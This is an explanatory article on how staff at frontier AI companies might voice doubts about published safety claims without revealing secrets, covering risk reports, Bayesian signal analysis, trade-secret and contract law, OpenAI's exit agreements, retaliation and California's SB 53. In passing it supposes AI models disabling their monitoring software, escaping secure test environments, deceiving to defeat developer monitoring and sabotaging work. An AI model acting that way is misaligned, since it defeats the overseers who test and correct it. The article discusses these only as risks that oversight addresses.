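# How AI company staff can signal doubts about safety claims without disclosing secrets

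## Doubting a safety claim without revealing a secret

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, regularly publish safety claims, or statements about how dangerous those models are. A typical claim is that "the risk is very low". The people best placed to judge a safety claim mostly work for the company that makes it, and some of them privately think it too optimistic. Much of what they know is confidential. Contracts and trade-secret law limit what they may share, and fear of retaliation can keep them quiet even when they could legally speak. Campaigners, researchers and former employees have therefore proposed ways for staff to make their doubts known without revealing the confidential facts behind them.

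### What the companies claim, and who can check it

Companies make safety claims in several kinds of document. A system card comes out with a new model and describes how the company tested it. A risk report is broader and sets out the company's evidence and conclusions about the dangers of its models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover dangers including help with biological weapons and sabotage by the AI systems themselves.

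Safety reports usually state their conclusions in a few words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned AI actions (actions in pursuit of aims the developers did not intend) would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company was also less confident than before in its assessment of one unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

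A rating like "low" would be hard to check even with all the evidence, and the public has only part of it. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for legal reasons and to protect intellectual property, public safety and privacy, and it commits the company to disclosing that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the final report unredacted, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with few redactions. The people who can compare the public claim with the full evidence therefore number in the hundreds, and nearly all of them are Anthropic employees.

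In August 2026, the public and private versions of Anthropic's Risk Report differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version said the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to the commentator Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The difference matters because Anthropic's policy makes a doubling of the rate of progress part of the definition of a capability threshold, at which heavier safeguards become necessary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed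 an early-warning threshold. The public statement was not false, but anyone who had read the private version would have been less sure of it, and an employee might reasonably want outsiders to know that.

Outside reviewers like METR close some of the gap. Anthropic had the right to veto the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but redacted nothing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But the most important evidence can be the hardest to publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds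 that it could help other developers move faster. Reviewers are also short of time and money. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom relays the complaint that METR and similar bodies struggle even to read and answer all of developers' safety claims.

Outsiders also cannot ask about a problem they have never heard of. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that became public through Anthropic's own report. The company's review of flagged conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company itself decided to do the review and publish the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls risk reports a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

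### Signal, disclosure and whistleblowing

A signal is an act or answer that changes other people's estimate of what someone believes, whether or not it states any facts. Disclosure means giving confidential facts to someone not authorised to have them. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger, usually with facts, to someone who can act on it.

An engineer at an AI company who tells a friend, "I think the risk is higher than we say," is sending a signal. The friend learns what the engineer believes but nothing new about any model. If the engineer adds that the newest model disabled its monitoring software in one test out of twenty, a result the company has kept confidential, the statement becomes a disclosure. If the engineer writes to a public authority that the company has broken the law by concealing a serious incident, that is whistleblowing. Sending the same letter to the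 company's own board would also be whistleblowing, but it would not be a disclosure in the sense used here, because the board is entitled to the facts.

*My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, in which former OpenAI researcher Saunders comments on the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, divides the information more finely. It separates personal opinions that reveal nothing confidential from confidential information, which can mean anything non-public, including internal conversations. Trade secrets are the confidential details of how a system works that a competitor could use to copy it. The engineer's bare sentence is an opinion, though some contracts restrict even opinions.

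A doubt about a risk rating often involves no misconduct. Two honest experts can disagree about the same test results. METR says that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and the company's were unsure how to interpret it. Rules designed around violations are poorly suited to such doubts. The *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) on the Institute for Law & AI's website, which give their authors' views and not the institute's, argue for protecting people who disclose risks to public safety even if nobody has violated a company policy.

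### Why doubt stays private

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The article neither names the employees who had doubts nor gives their number, so "many" could mean a twentieth of the research staff or half of it.

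Staff hold back partly for financial reasons. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, most OpenAI staff work at will, meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and dismissal could cost them large future payouts. Saunders recalls that OpenAI threatened to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who would not sign a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids them from criticizing the employer even if they reveal nothing confidential.

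Loyalty can also keep staff silent, though less visibly. People who join a company because they think it is more careful than its rivals may worry that doubting it publicly will help those rivals. Anthropic's own policy includes a version of this argument, that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An employee who accepts that reasoning can think a safety claim is too optimistic and still see no good in saying so outside the company. This fits the pattern that Transformer's reporter describes among whistleblowers in general, who usually raise a concern informally more than once, then try an official channel, and approach the press only when both have failed.

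Staff may also stay silent because they don't know what their colleagues think. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many members of a group privately reject a view but each believes that most of the others accept it. Suppose 40 of the 100 researchers on a project doubt a safety claim, and each would speak up if they knew that at least ten colleagues agreed. Because nobody has spoken yet, each doubter assumes that hardly anyone shares the doubt and stays silent too, which misleads the other 39 in the same way. The silence can continue even if nobody is threatened, and publishing the count of 40 would be enough to end it.

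It is uncertain how common this is at AI companies. Mills describes debates inside both firms over whether to release or even train further models, so staff there must know that some colleagues have doubts, but they could still be badly wrong about how many. Restricted access makes this error more likely, because an employee who has read only the redacted report may assume that the people with the full version are satisfied.

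### How much an outsider can learn from a bare signal

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on what a signal without facts is worth. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a safety claim is wrong, in the sense that the true risk is materially higher than the company says. The outsider asks one employee who has seen the evidence. Such employees would signal doubt 60% of the time if the claim is wrong, and 20% of the time if it is right, since some people worry too much and others misread the data. If the employee signals doubt, then

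P(wrong | signal) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%.

Of 1,000 such claims, 100 are wrong and 900 are right. Employees signal doubt about 60 of the wrong claims and 180 of the right ones, so 60 of the 240 doubted claims are wrong. A signal therefore raises the outsider's estimate of the chance that a claim is wrong from 10% to 25%, without revealing any facts about a model. If the employee had expressed no doubt, the estimate would have fallen to about 5%.

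The result depends on the ratio between the two rates, here three to one. If fear cuts both rates by nine-tenths, to 6% and 2%, the ratio is unchanged, and a voiced doubt still raises the chance to 25%. Silence, however, now lowers it only from 10% to 9.6%, so the absence of complaints in a frightened workforce is almost worthless as evidence that a claim is sound.

The strength of a signal also depends on how many people could have spoken. The calculation above concerns one employee whom the outsider picked and asked. If ten employees each decide independently whether to speak, at the original rates, at least one of them will signal doubt about 89% of the time even when the claim is right. An outsider who hears only that "someone at the company is worried" should then raise the chance that the claim is wrong from 10% to about 11%. Most anonymous quotations in the press have this weakness,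 so a count of doubters is much more informative when the outsider also knows how many people could have spoken. Two independent doubters would raise the chance to 50%, but colleagues who have read the same report and discussed it are not independent, so the second doubter adds less evidence than the first.

The ratio depends in turn on what the sender gives up by signaling. Economists use "cheap talk" to mean a message that someone can send without giving up or committing to anything. A worried expert can write an anonymous note calling the company reckless, but so can someone with a grudge. People can still learn from cheap talk when the speaker has little reason to mislead them. A costly signal is an act that would be a bad deal for anyone who did not hold the belief. For example, an employee who bets a month's pay that a model will fail a safety test expects to lose the money if they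 privately think it will pass. If the prospect of such a loss lowered the two rates to 30% and 2%, one signal would raise the chance that the claim is wrong from 10% to 62.5%.

A personal sacrifice makes an employee's doubt credible only to the extent that it deters people who don't hold the doubt more than people who do. Resigning and forfeiting shares is credible for this reason, but it also deters nearly everyone with real but moderate doubts, which may be the doubts a company could most easily act on.

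### Staff views in the risk report itself

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that risk reports include employees' views. Anyone reading a safety claim would then also see whether employees doubt it.

Anthropic already does something similar. It published its 2025 pilot report with an internal review by two staff members, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Its current policy requires those who write a risk report to seek internal feedback. This feedback goes to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, and after approval to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. The policy does not require anyone to publish the feedback.

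The company has also used staff opinion as evidence in its own favour. Its February 2026 claim of very low risk from automated research rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion on other grounds but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. The survey was about how staff used the model. Asking them whether they believed the safety claim would be more useful to a reader who cannot see the redacted pages.

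### Four channels and five tests

Staff could also express doubt through four other channels. In an anonymous survey, staff answer questions about a claim and the organiser publishes only totals; AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, has opened one to employees of six frontier developers. In an internal betting market, staff trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so others can read the price as a probability. In an information escrow, an employee deposits a statement with a third party, who releases it only under agreed conditions, for instance once five colleagues have deposited similar ones. A hotline is a permanent channel for reporting concerns, often anonymously, within the company or to a public authority.

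One test of any such channel is how much its signal should change a reasonable outsider's view. "Thirty of the 50 people who read the full report think the rating too low" should change that view much more than "staff have concerns". A second test is how believable the signal is, which depends on whether the audience has grounds to think that the senders work at the company, have seen the relevant evidence and would not have said the same thing regardless of what it showed.

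The third test, what the sender stands to lose, conflicts with the second. Anonymity protects the sender's career but removes the personal risk that would have made the doubt convincing. A trusted intermediary can ease the conflict by vouching for people it does not name. Saunders imagines an independent organisation with enough standing to announce that it has received several confidential concerns, cannot share the details, and thinks the company is not behaving responsibly on a particular issue.

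Fourth, a channel can leak information about the company's secrets and about the sender. Even a bare opinion can leak a little. If an employee had said in August 2026 that the public sentence about research speed sounded too sure, a competitor could have inferred that the private estimate was close to two. A betting contract on whether an unreleased model will pass a certain test reveals that the model exists. The sender's anonymity depends on the size of the anonymity set, the group of people who could have sent the signal. If only four people ran the experiment in question, an unsigned doubt about it is barely anonymous.

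The last test is whether anyone must respond. Anthropic's policy commits the company to promptly investigating reports of suspected noncompliance, but AIWI describes the channel for those reports as covering breaches of the safety policy. An employee who only thinks that "low" should read "moderate" has no breach to report. That opinion counts as internal feedback, which the company has promised to pass to its leadership but has not promised to answer.

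## When an opinion breaks a confidentiality duty

An employee who thinks a published risk rating is too low may reason that an opinion is not a secret, so stating it breaches nothing. Written out, the argument runs:

1. A doubt about a safety claim is an opinion, and an opinion is not confidential information.
2. Stating the doubt gives listeners no confidential information.
3. The employee has promised only to keep confidential information secret.
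4. Therefore, stating the doubt breaks no duty.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. US trade-secret law mostly supports the premise that an opinion is not a secret. The premise about what the employee has promised is often false, because many contracts restrict more than secrets. Whether listeners learn anything confidential depends on how and when the employee states the doubt, and on what question the employee is answering.

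### What counts as a trade secret

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. An employee misappropriates a trade secret by disclosing or using it without consent while knowing they had a duty to keep it secret. The company can then sue, and prosecutors can sometimes bring criminal charges.

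A recipe for training a model easily passes both tests. An employee's private belief that "low" should read "moderate" does not look like a trade secret, since a rival could build nothing with it. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, supports this view. Under it, facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but skills and abilities developed at work cannot. Test results are facts, while judging what they mean is closer to a skill.

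But some opinions belong to the company. If a safety team's internal memo puts the chance of sabotage at 12%, that figure is an opinion, but it is also scientific information that the company produced and guards. An employee who repeats it may disclose a trade secret, just as if they had repeated a test score. Even an internal analysis that draws only on published papers can qualify as a trade secret, because the model instruction allows for novel combinations of public information. So the first premise holds for an employee's own bare doubt, but not for every opinion the employee has heard at work.

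The company must prove that the information was secret. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned a $40 million jury verdict in *Comet Technologies v. XP Power*. *9th Circ. Ruling Exposes A Flaw In Federal Trade Secrets Law* (Wiseman and Weikel, 2026) explains that the trial judge had wrongly placed the burden of proof for one element on the defendant. According to IP Update, that element was whether others could readily ascertain the alleged secrets by proper means. So information that an outsider could easily work out from a published risk report is not a federal trade secret. Companies have less trouble showing that they tried to keep information secret. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) describes a case in which an employment agreement alone was enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

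### What contracts add

Technology companies often ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements too, and these can cover far more than trade secrets. A colleague's remark in a meeting may have no economic value and still be confidential under the contract. *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter's advice to companies, recommends clauses that forbid disclosure without written consent and continue to apply after the job ends. It also recommends letting employees use confidential information only to do their jobs.

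A ban on using confidential information for anything other than work could cover an opinion. Suppose an employee reads an unpublished evaluation and tells a journalist, "The rating is too low." The employee has not disclosed any of the evaluation, but the company could argue that the employee used it for something other than work. A former OpenAI employee now at METR takes a similarly strict view in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, saying that confidentiality agreements rule out any criticism "based on something you observed internally". This is one signatory's interpretation, and courts don't have to accept it. The employee could reply that the promise was to protect information, and that a bare opinion discloses none. The outcome would depend on the exact clause, and few employees will want to risk a lawsuit to find out.

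Companies have legitimate reasons to want confidentiality. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring someone with access to them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. These reasons apply only weakly to an opinion such as "I think the rating is too low."

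Non-disparagement clauses restrict that sentence directly. OpenAI's exit agreement barred disparaging statements to any third party made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", with no exception for criticism based on public information. Whistleblower Network News quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's example of a former employee who might break the agreement by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper was low-quality. For anyone who signed such a clause, the third premise is false, so the argument fails even if the opinion reveals nothing.

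### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI had used lifelong non-disparagement terms since at least 2017, according to the LessWrong post. In 2019 it began threatening to cancel vested equity, the stake in the company that staff had already earned. Piper's reporting for Vox made the arrangement public in May 2024. One termination letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose their vested units. In two cases the documents expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer.

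One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their equity. Equity he couldn't sell would be worth little to him, so OpenAI could put nearly the same pressure on him without taking it back.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised the day after the first article. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published incorporation documents for OpenAI's equity holding company, which Altman had signed in April 2023. The documents gave the company broad power to cancel equity or block its sale. On 23 May, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company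 was dropping the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork. OpenAI also released former employees from the clause unless the company had promised not to disparage them either.

After the release, the public could not immediately tell who was free to speak, because the agreement also required signatories to keep its terms secret. One former employee noticed that the release email lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, and had to write back for permission to mention it. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom five had publicly reported being free of the terms. It therefore invited former staff to declare that they were not bound, so that the silence of others would be more informative.

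It is uncertain how much of the agreement a court would have enforced. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people equity they had already earned. The METR employee, who had signed, later received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. But a clause can keep a careful person quiet even if it would fail in court. The employee recalled being influenced less by the money than by wanting a reputation for keeping agreements, so that AI companies would continue to share confidential information.

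### Where the law overrides the contract

Some limits on these contracts are well settled, but they mainly protect reports to particular recipients. The first is the immunity that the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added to the U.S. Code (2018). Nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court documents filed under seal and applies to contractors and consultants, but it does not excuse unauthorised access to the material. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that doesn't cannot recover attorney fees or exemplary damages (meant to punish) from an employee who received no notice.

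The immunity covers the disclosure of actual secrets, which is more protection than an employee needs to state a bare opinion. But it requires a suspected violation of law, and an honest disagreement over a risk rating doesn't involve one. The text also refers only to liability under trade-secret law. An employee sued for breach of contract would have to rely on other statutes, or on the courts' power to refuse to enforce contracts that violate public policy.

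Contracts also cannot bar staff from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, about possible violations. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains that SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede such contact, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Arnold & Porter count 34 enforcement actions over restrictive terms, against both public and private companies. In July 2024, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to act against the company, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. According to Whistleblower Network News, they alleged that staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

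Senator Charles Grassley (2024) then asked OpenAI to say by 15 August whether it had removed the restrictive terms and how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities. OpenAI's current policy, published in January (OpenAI, 2026), allows staff to report concerns to outside authorities without telling the company first. The SEC rule remains in force, but Debevoise write that the agency has given less priority to enforcing it under the Trump administration.

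Labour law protects some conversations even when no authority is involved. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees who are not supervisors the right to act together over their working conditions. Researchers who compare notes on understaffed safety teams or punishing release schedules have a good claim to that protection. Public criticism of the product is riskier. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. By analogy, "this model is unsafe to release" may count as criticism of a product, while "we have no time to test it" is also about working conditions.

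Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, and LawAI calls section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for their employees. It covers reports of violations of any law, whether made to a government agency or within the company, and bars employers from adopting policies against such reports. Other California statutes limit contracts that would silence staff about working conditions or unlawful acts in the workplace. None of these laws gives an employee a general right to tell the public that a lawful safety claim is too optimistic. Whether an anti-retaliation statute covers a doubt is a separate question from whether a contract may forbid expressing it.

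Disclosures to the press are the least protected, as *UL LLC v. Callington* (2025) shows. Joshua Callington audited working conditions at suppliers for UL, which does these audits for its customers. He became a named source for a *New York Times* article on auditors' failure to detect migrant child labour. UL found that he had transferred more than 76,000 documents to himself and given some to the newspaper. It dismissed him and sued for trade-secret misappropriation and breach of contract.

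Callington argued that he was a whistleblower and that his statements served the public interest. Judge Andrea Wood, of the federal district court in northern Illinois, agreed that the subject was of public interest. But according to Arnold & Porter, she held that laws protecting disclosures to government do not create a public policy protecting disclosures of an employer's confidential information to the press. The decision does not bind other courts, and because it concerned documents, it leaves open what would have happened if Callington had given the reporter only his opinion of the audits. Still, it shows that the importance of a subject will not necessarily excuse an employee whose opinion reveals confidential facts.

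EU law leaves employees somewhat more room to speak publicly. Under the EU's whistleblower rules, which OpenAI's policy covers in an appendix, an employee can lawfully go public about a breach of EU law in limited circumstances. These include cases where the employee has already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action in time, or where the employee reasonably believes the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. An employee who merely disagrees with a risk rating would still find it hard to qualify.

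### Three hard cases

The law is much less settled on the remaining premise, that stating a doubt gives listeners no confidential information. The federal statute defines neither "disclosure" nor "use", and both *Callington* and *Comet* involved thousands of documents, so one can only infer how a court would treat a secret that listeners deduce from an opinion. Defamation law offers an analogy. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to exempt all opinions from libel claims, because a sentence beginning "in my opinion" can still imply facts. A court could similarly find that an opinion discloses a secret by implying it.

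An opinion can reveal confidential information if it includes a number that only an insider could hold. Suppose an employee says, "I put the chance that our next model could guide a novice through making a pathogen at 41%," and the company has published estimates near 1% for every released model. Listeners can deduce that a new model exists, that someone has tested it for this danger, and that the results were worrying. A rival might change its release plans, so the information plausibly has economic value. The employee could answer that 41% is a personal judgement, and therefore closer to skill than to fact, but that defence would be weak if the model had succeeded in 41 of 100 confidential trials.

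A more precise estimate reveals more confidential information. A choice among 100 equally likely percentages carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information, while a choice between "above one in ten" and "below one in ten" carries at most one bit. A rougher answer is consistent with many more possible test results, but it still reveals that there is an unreleased model to worry about, unless the employee ties the estimate to a model the public already knows.

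**A doubt whose timing reveals a test.** Suppose outsiders know that a company is testing this week whether a model can escape its secure environment, and they think there is a 20% chance that it will. An employee who has publicly supported the company's risk rating withdraws that support the next morning. Assume that such an employee would do so 50% of the time after an escape and 1% of the time otherwise. Then

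P(escape | withdrawal) = (0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.100 / 0.108 ≈ 93%.

An employee who says "I no longer agree with the rating" states no test result, but listeners can be nearly certain what the result was. If the employee had waited for a survey at the end of the quarter, many other events could have explained the change of opinion. If the probability of such a change is 60% after an escape and 30% otherwise, the same calculation gives a 33% probability that an escape occurred. Collecting opinions on fixed dates therefore protects secrets, but a warning delayed by three months may arrive after the model's release.

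A one-word answer to a precise question can reveal a secret. Suppose a journalist asks, "Did the unreleased model escape in its last test?" and the employee says, "Yes." The reply carries at most one bit of information, but that bit is the confidential result, because the question already contained everything else. Calling the reply an opinion would not help, and this is the case in which a court would most likely find a disclosure.

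Refusing to answer can also reveal a secret. An employee who answers "no" to nine questions and "no comment" to the tenth has probably revealed that the tenth answer is yes. "No comment" protects a secret only if the employee says it just as readily when there is nothing to hide.

### How the wording of a question decides what an answer leaks

Anyone who collects doubts from staff can avoid much of this risk by choosing the questions carefully. The table compares five questions that an employee might answer "yes" to. Its legal assessments are inferences from the statutes and typical contract terms.

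| Question | What "yes" tells a listener | Likely legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the newest internal model escape in its last test? | A specific result, and that the model exists | High: the answer completes a confidential fact |
| Have you seen unpublished results that contradict the rating? | That such results exist | Fairly high: their existence may be confidential |
| Have you come to doubt the rating since Monday? | That something probably happened this week | Depends on what outsiders know about the test schedule |
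| Do you think the published rating is too low? | What the employee believes | Low under trade-secret law, but a strict contract could still forbid it |
| Judging only by the published report, is the rating too low? | What the employee thinks of a public document | Lowest, unless a non-disparagement clause applies |

Asking staff to judge only the published report is the safest option but the least useful, because any expert could do that. Staff are worth asking because they have seen more. An answer that draws on private evidence can change listeners' minds only if it reveals something about that evidence, so the practical aim is an answer that many different facts could explain. Suppose an employee calls the rating too low, and any of eight undisclosed problems could have led them to say so. Listeners learn that an informed person disagrees with the company, but if they have no reason to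 favour one problem, each has only a one-in-eight chance of being the reason.

The fourth question is therefore usually the best compromise. It is about a statement the company has already published, and it does not mention a particular test, date or unreleased model. Adding "and why?" would remove most of the protection, because people explain their doubts by citing facts.

Anthropic already accepts a similar separation for outside reviewers of its risk reports. Under its policy, it asks them to publish any disagreement with a report's key claims and to say whether the redactions matter to that disagreement, without revealing the redacted content. The arrangement does not cover employees, but the company would struggle to argue that such a statement necessarily discloses a secret. The policy also commits Anthropic not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from publicly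 raising safety concerns, though it leaves confidentiality agreements in place. OpenAI (2026) also distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, but its policy lists unauthorised disclosures, including leaks to the media, as misconduct.

The METR employee who commented on the LessWrong post favours a version that the company consents to. The company would underline specific statements, such as a promise to pause development at a certain level of capability, and employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions that the public could read beside them. Consent would largely remove the contractual risk, because the company would have invited the criticism. Free-text caveats could still reveal confidential facts, so a company worried about its secrets would probably prefer a fixed set of answers.

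## Retaliation, and which doubts whistleblower laws protect

An employee whose contract allows them to voice a doubt can still be punished for doing so. A company may dismiss at-will staff for any reason that the law does not forbid. Whistleblower statutes generally forbid retaliation, which means punishing someone for raising a concern, only when the employee has made a protected disclosure. This is a report whose content, recipient and underlying belief meet the statute's conditions. Few of these statutes cover a bare doubt about a risk rating, but some come much closer than others.

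### Penalties short of dismissal

The Supreme Court took a broad view of retaliation in *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006). A railway had moved a forklift operator to harder and dirtier track work after she complained of sex discrimination. The Court held that the move could be retaliation even though her job classification had not changed, because it might have discouraged a reasonable worker from complaining. That was a discrimination case, and other statutes use different standards. In *Yanowitz v. L'Oréal* (2005), the California Supreme Court required a material effect on the terms or conditions of employment, but allowed courts to consider the combined effect of a series of small injuries.

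An AI company can penalise a researcher without cutting their pay or changing their title. It can give a promising project to someone else, reduce the researcher's computing power, or withdraw their access to an unreleased model. It can also grant them less new equity or, as OpenAI once threatened, exclude them from the events at which staff sell their shares. Losing model access is especially damaging because the researcher can no longer check later safety claims, and the company can plausibly describe the change as ordinary security.

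Quiet penalties are hard to prove because companies often make the same decisions for innocent reasons. Suppose a company moves 20% of its researchers to new projects every year, but moves 30% of those who have voiced doubts. Of 100 doubters, it moves 30, and 20 of those would have moved anyway. The other 10 were moved in retaliation, but any one of the 30 has only a one-in-three chance of being among them. A civil court normally asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, so none of them would win a case on these figures alone. A researcher would need other evidence, such as a revealing email or a penalty that came days after the report.

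### Evidence of retaliation

In the best-known dispute at an AI company, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He was a researcher on its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo calling the company's security inadequate against theft by foreign governments. He said he sent it to some board members after a serious security incident, and the company formally warned him for doing so. By his account, OpenAI said it was dismissing him for leaking, because he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers. He said he had removed anything sensitive first. He also said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo.

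OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised internally had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Outsiders have seen neither the memo nor the personnel file, so they cannot tell which account is right. Both grounds could also have contributed, since a company that already resents an employee may punish a minor breach that it would have forgiven in someone else.

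There is more evidence of fear than of proven retaliation. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously. A survey of frontier-lab employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) points to a different reason for silence. According to Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, none of the respondents was confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded AIWI, and the article doesn't say how many people responded, so the unanimous answer could come from a handful of people already in touch with a whistleblower charity.

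Large surveys of other workplaces have measured retaliation rates, but the results vary widely. In 2010 the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, collected about 42,000 responses from federal staff. Among those who had reported wrongdoing and believed that others had identified them as the source, about a third said they had been threatened with reprisals or had suffered them. A 1992 survey had found nearly the same share. Among American employees who had reported misconduct, the share who told the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit research group, that they then experienced retaliation was 22% in 2011, 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020.

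Employers' behavior probably doesn't account for all of the more than threefold increase in reported retaliation in the United States over nine years, so some of it must come from how the survey recruited people or worded its questions. Both surveys record what employees perceived, which can include decisions that were not retaliatory and miss penalties they did not notice. They also leave out employees who stayed silent, perhaps because they expected worse treatment than those who spoke up. Neither survey gives a retaliation rate for AI researchers who dispute a risk rating, but both suggest that expecting some penalty is reasonable.

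### What California's SB 53 protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to meet this threshold in January 2026, although Anthropic had already published a compliance framework under the law. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

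The strongest protection goes to a "covered employee", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the statute, defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model, and a model using deception to defeat its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities fits easily, but it is less clear whether someone who trains them does. LawAI notes that a court could read the definition to include anyone with a role in information security, or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks. The definition excludes contractors unless a court treats them as employees. Ganz and Koch report that legislators removed protection for outside evaluation organisations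 at the last minute.

A covered employee can report two things. One is a violation of the act's transparency rules. The other is a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that arises from a catastrophic risk, and this needs no violation at all. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

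- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These limits exclude some very serious dangers. LawAI points out that the act might not cover a model that seemed likely to cause hundreds of deaths in separate accidents, or one that helped a human direct a huge cyberattack. The act also gives no figure for how probable a "material" risk must be, so an evaluator who sees a 1% chance of a thousand deaths cannot tell from the text whether that risk is material.

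San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues that companies could lawfully have punished many of the insiders who have already spoken out, because of their job titles or because they caught a problem before it did damage. This criticism is fair for reports of danger, but the article goes too far when it describes protection as limited to large harms. The law also protects staff who report a breach of its transparency rules, even if the breach has hurt nobody.

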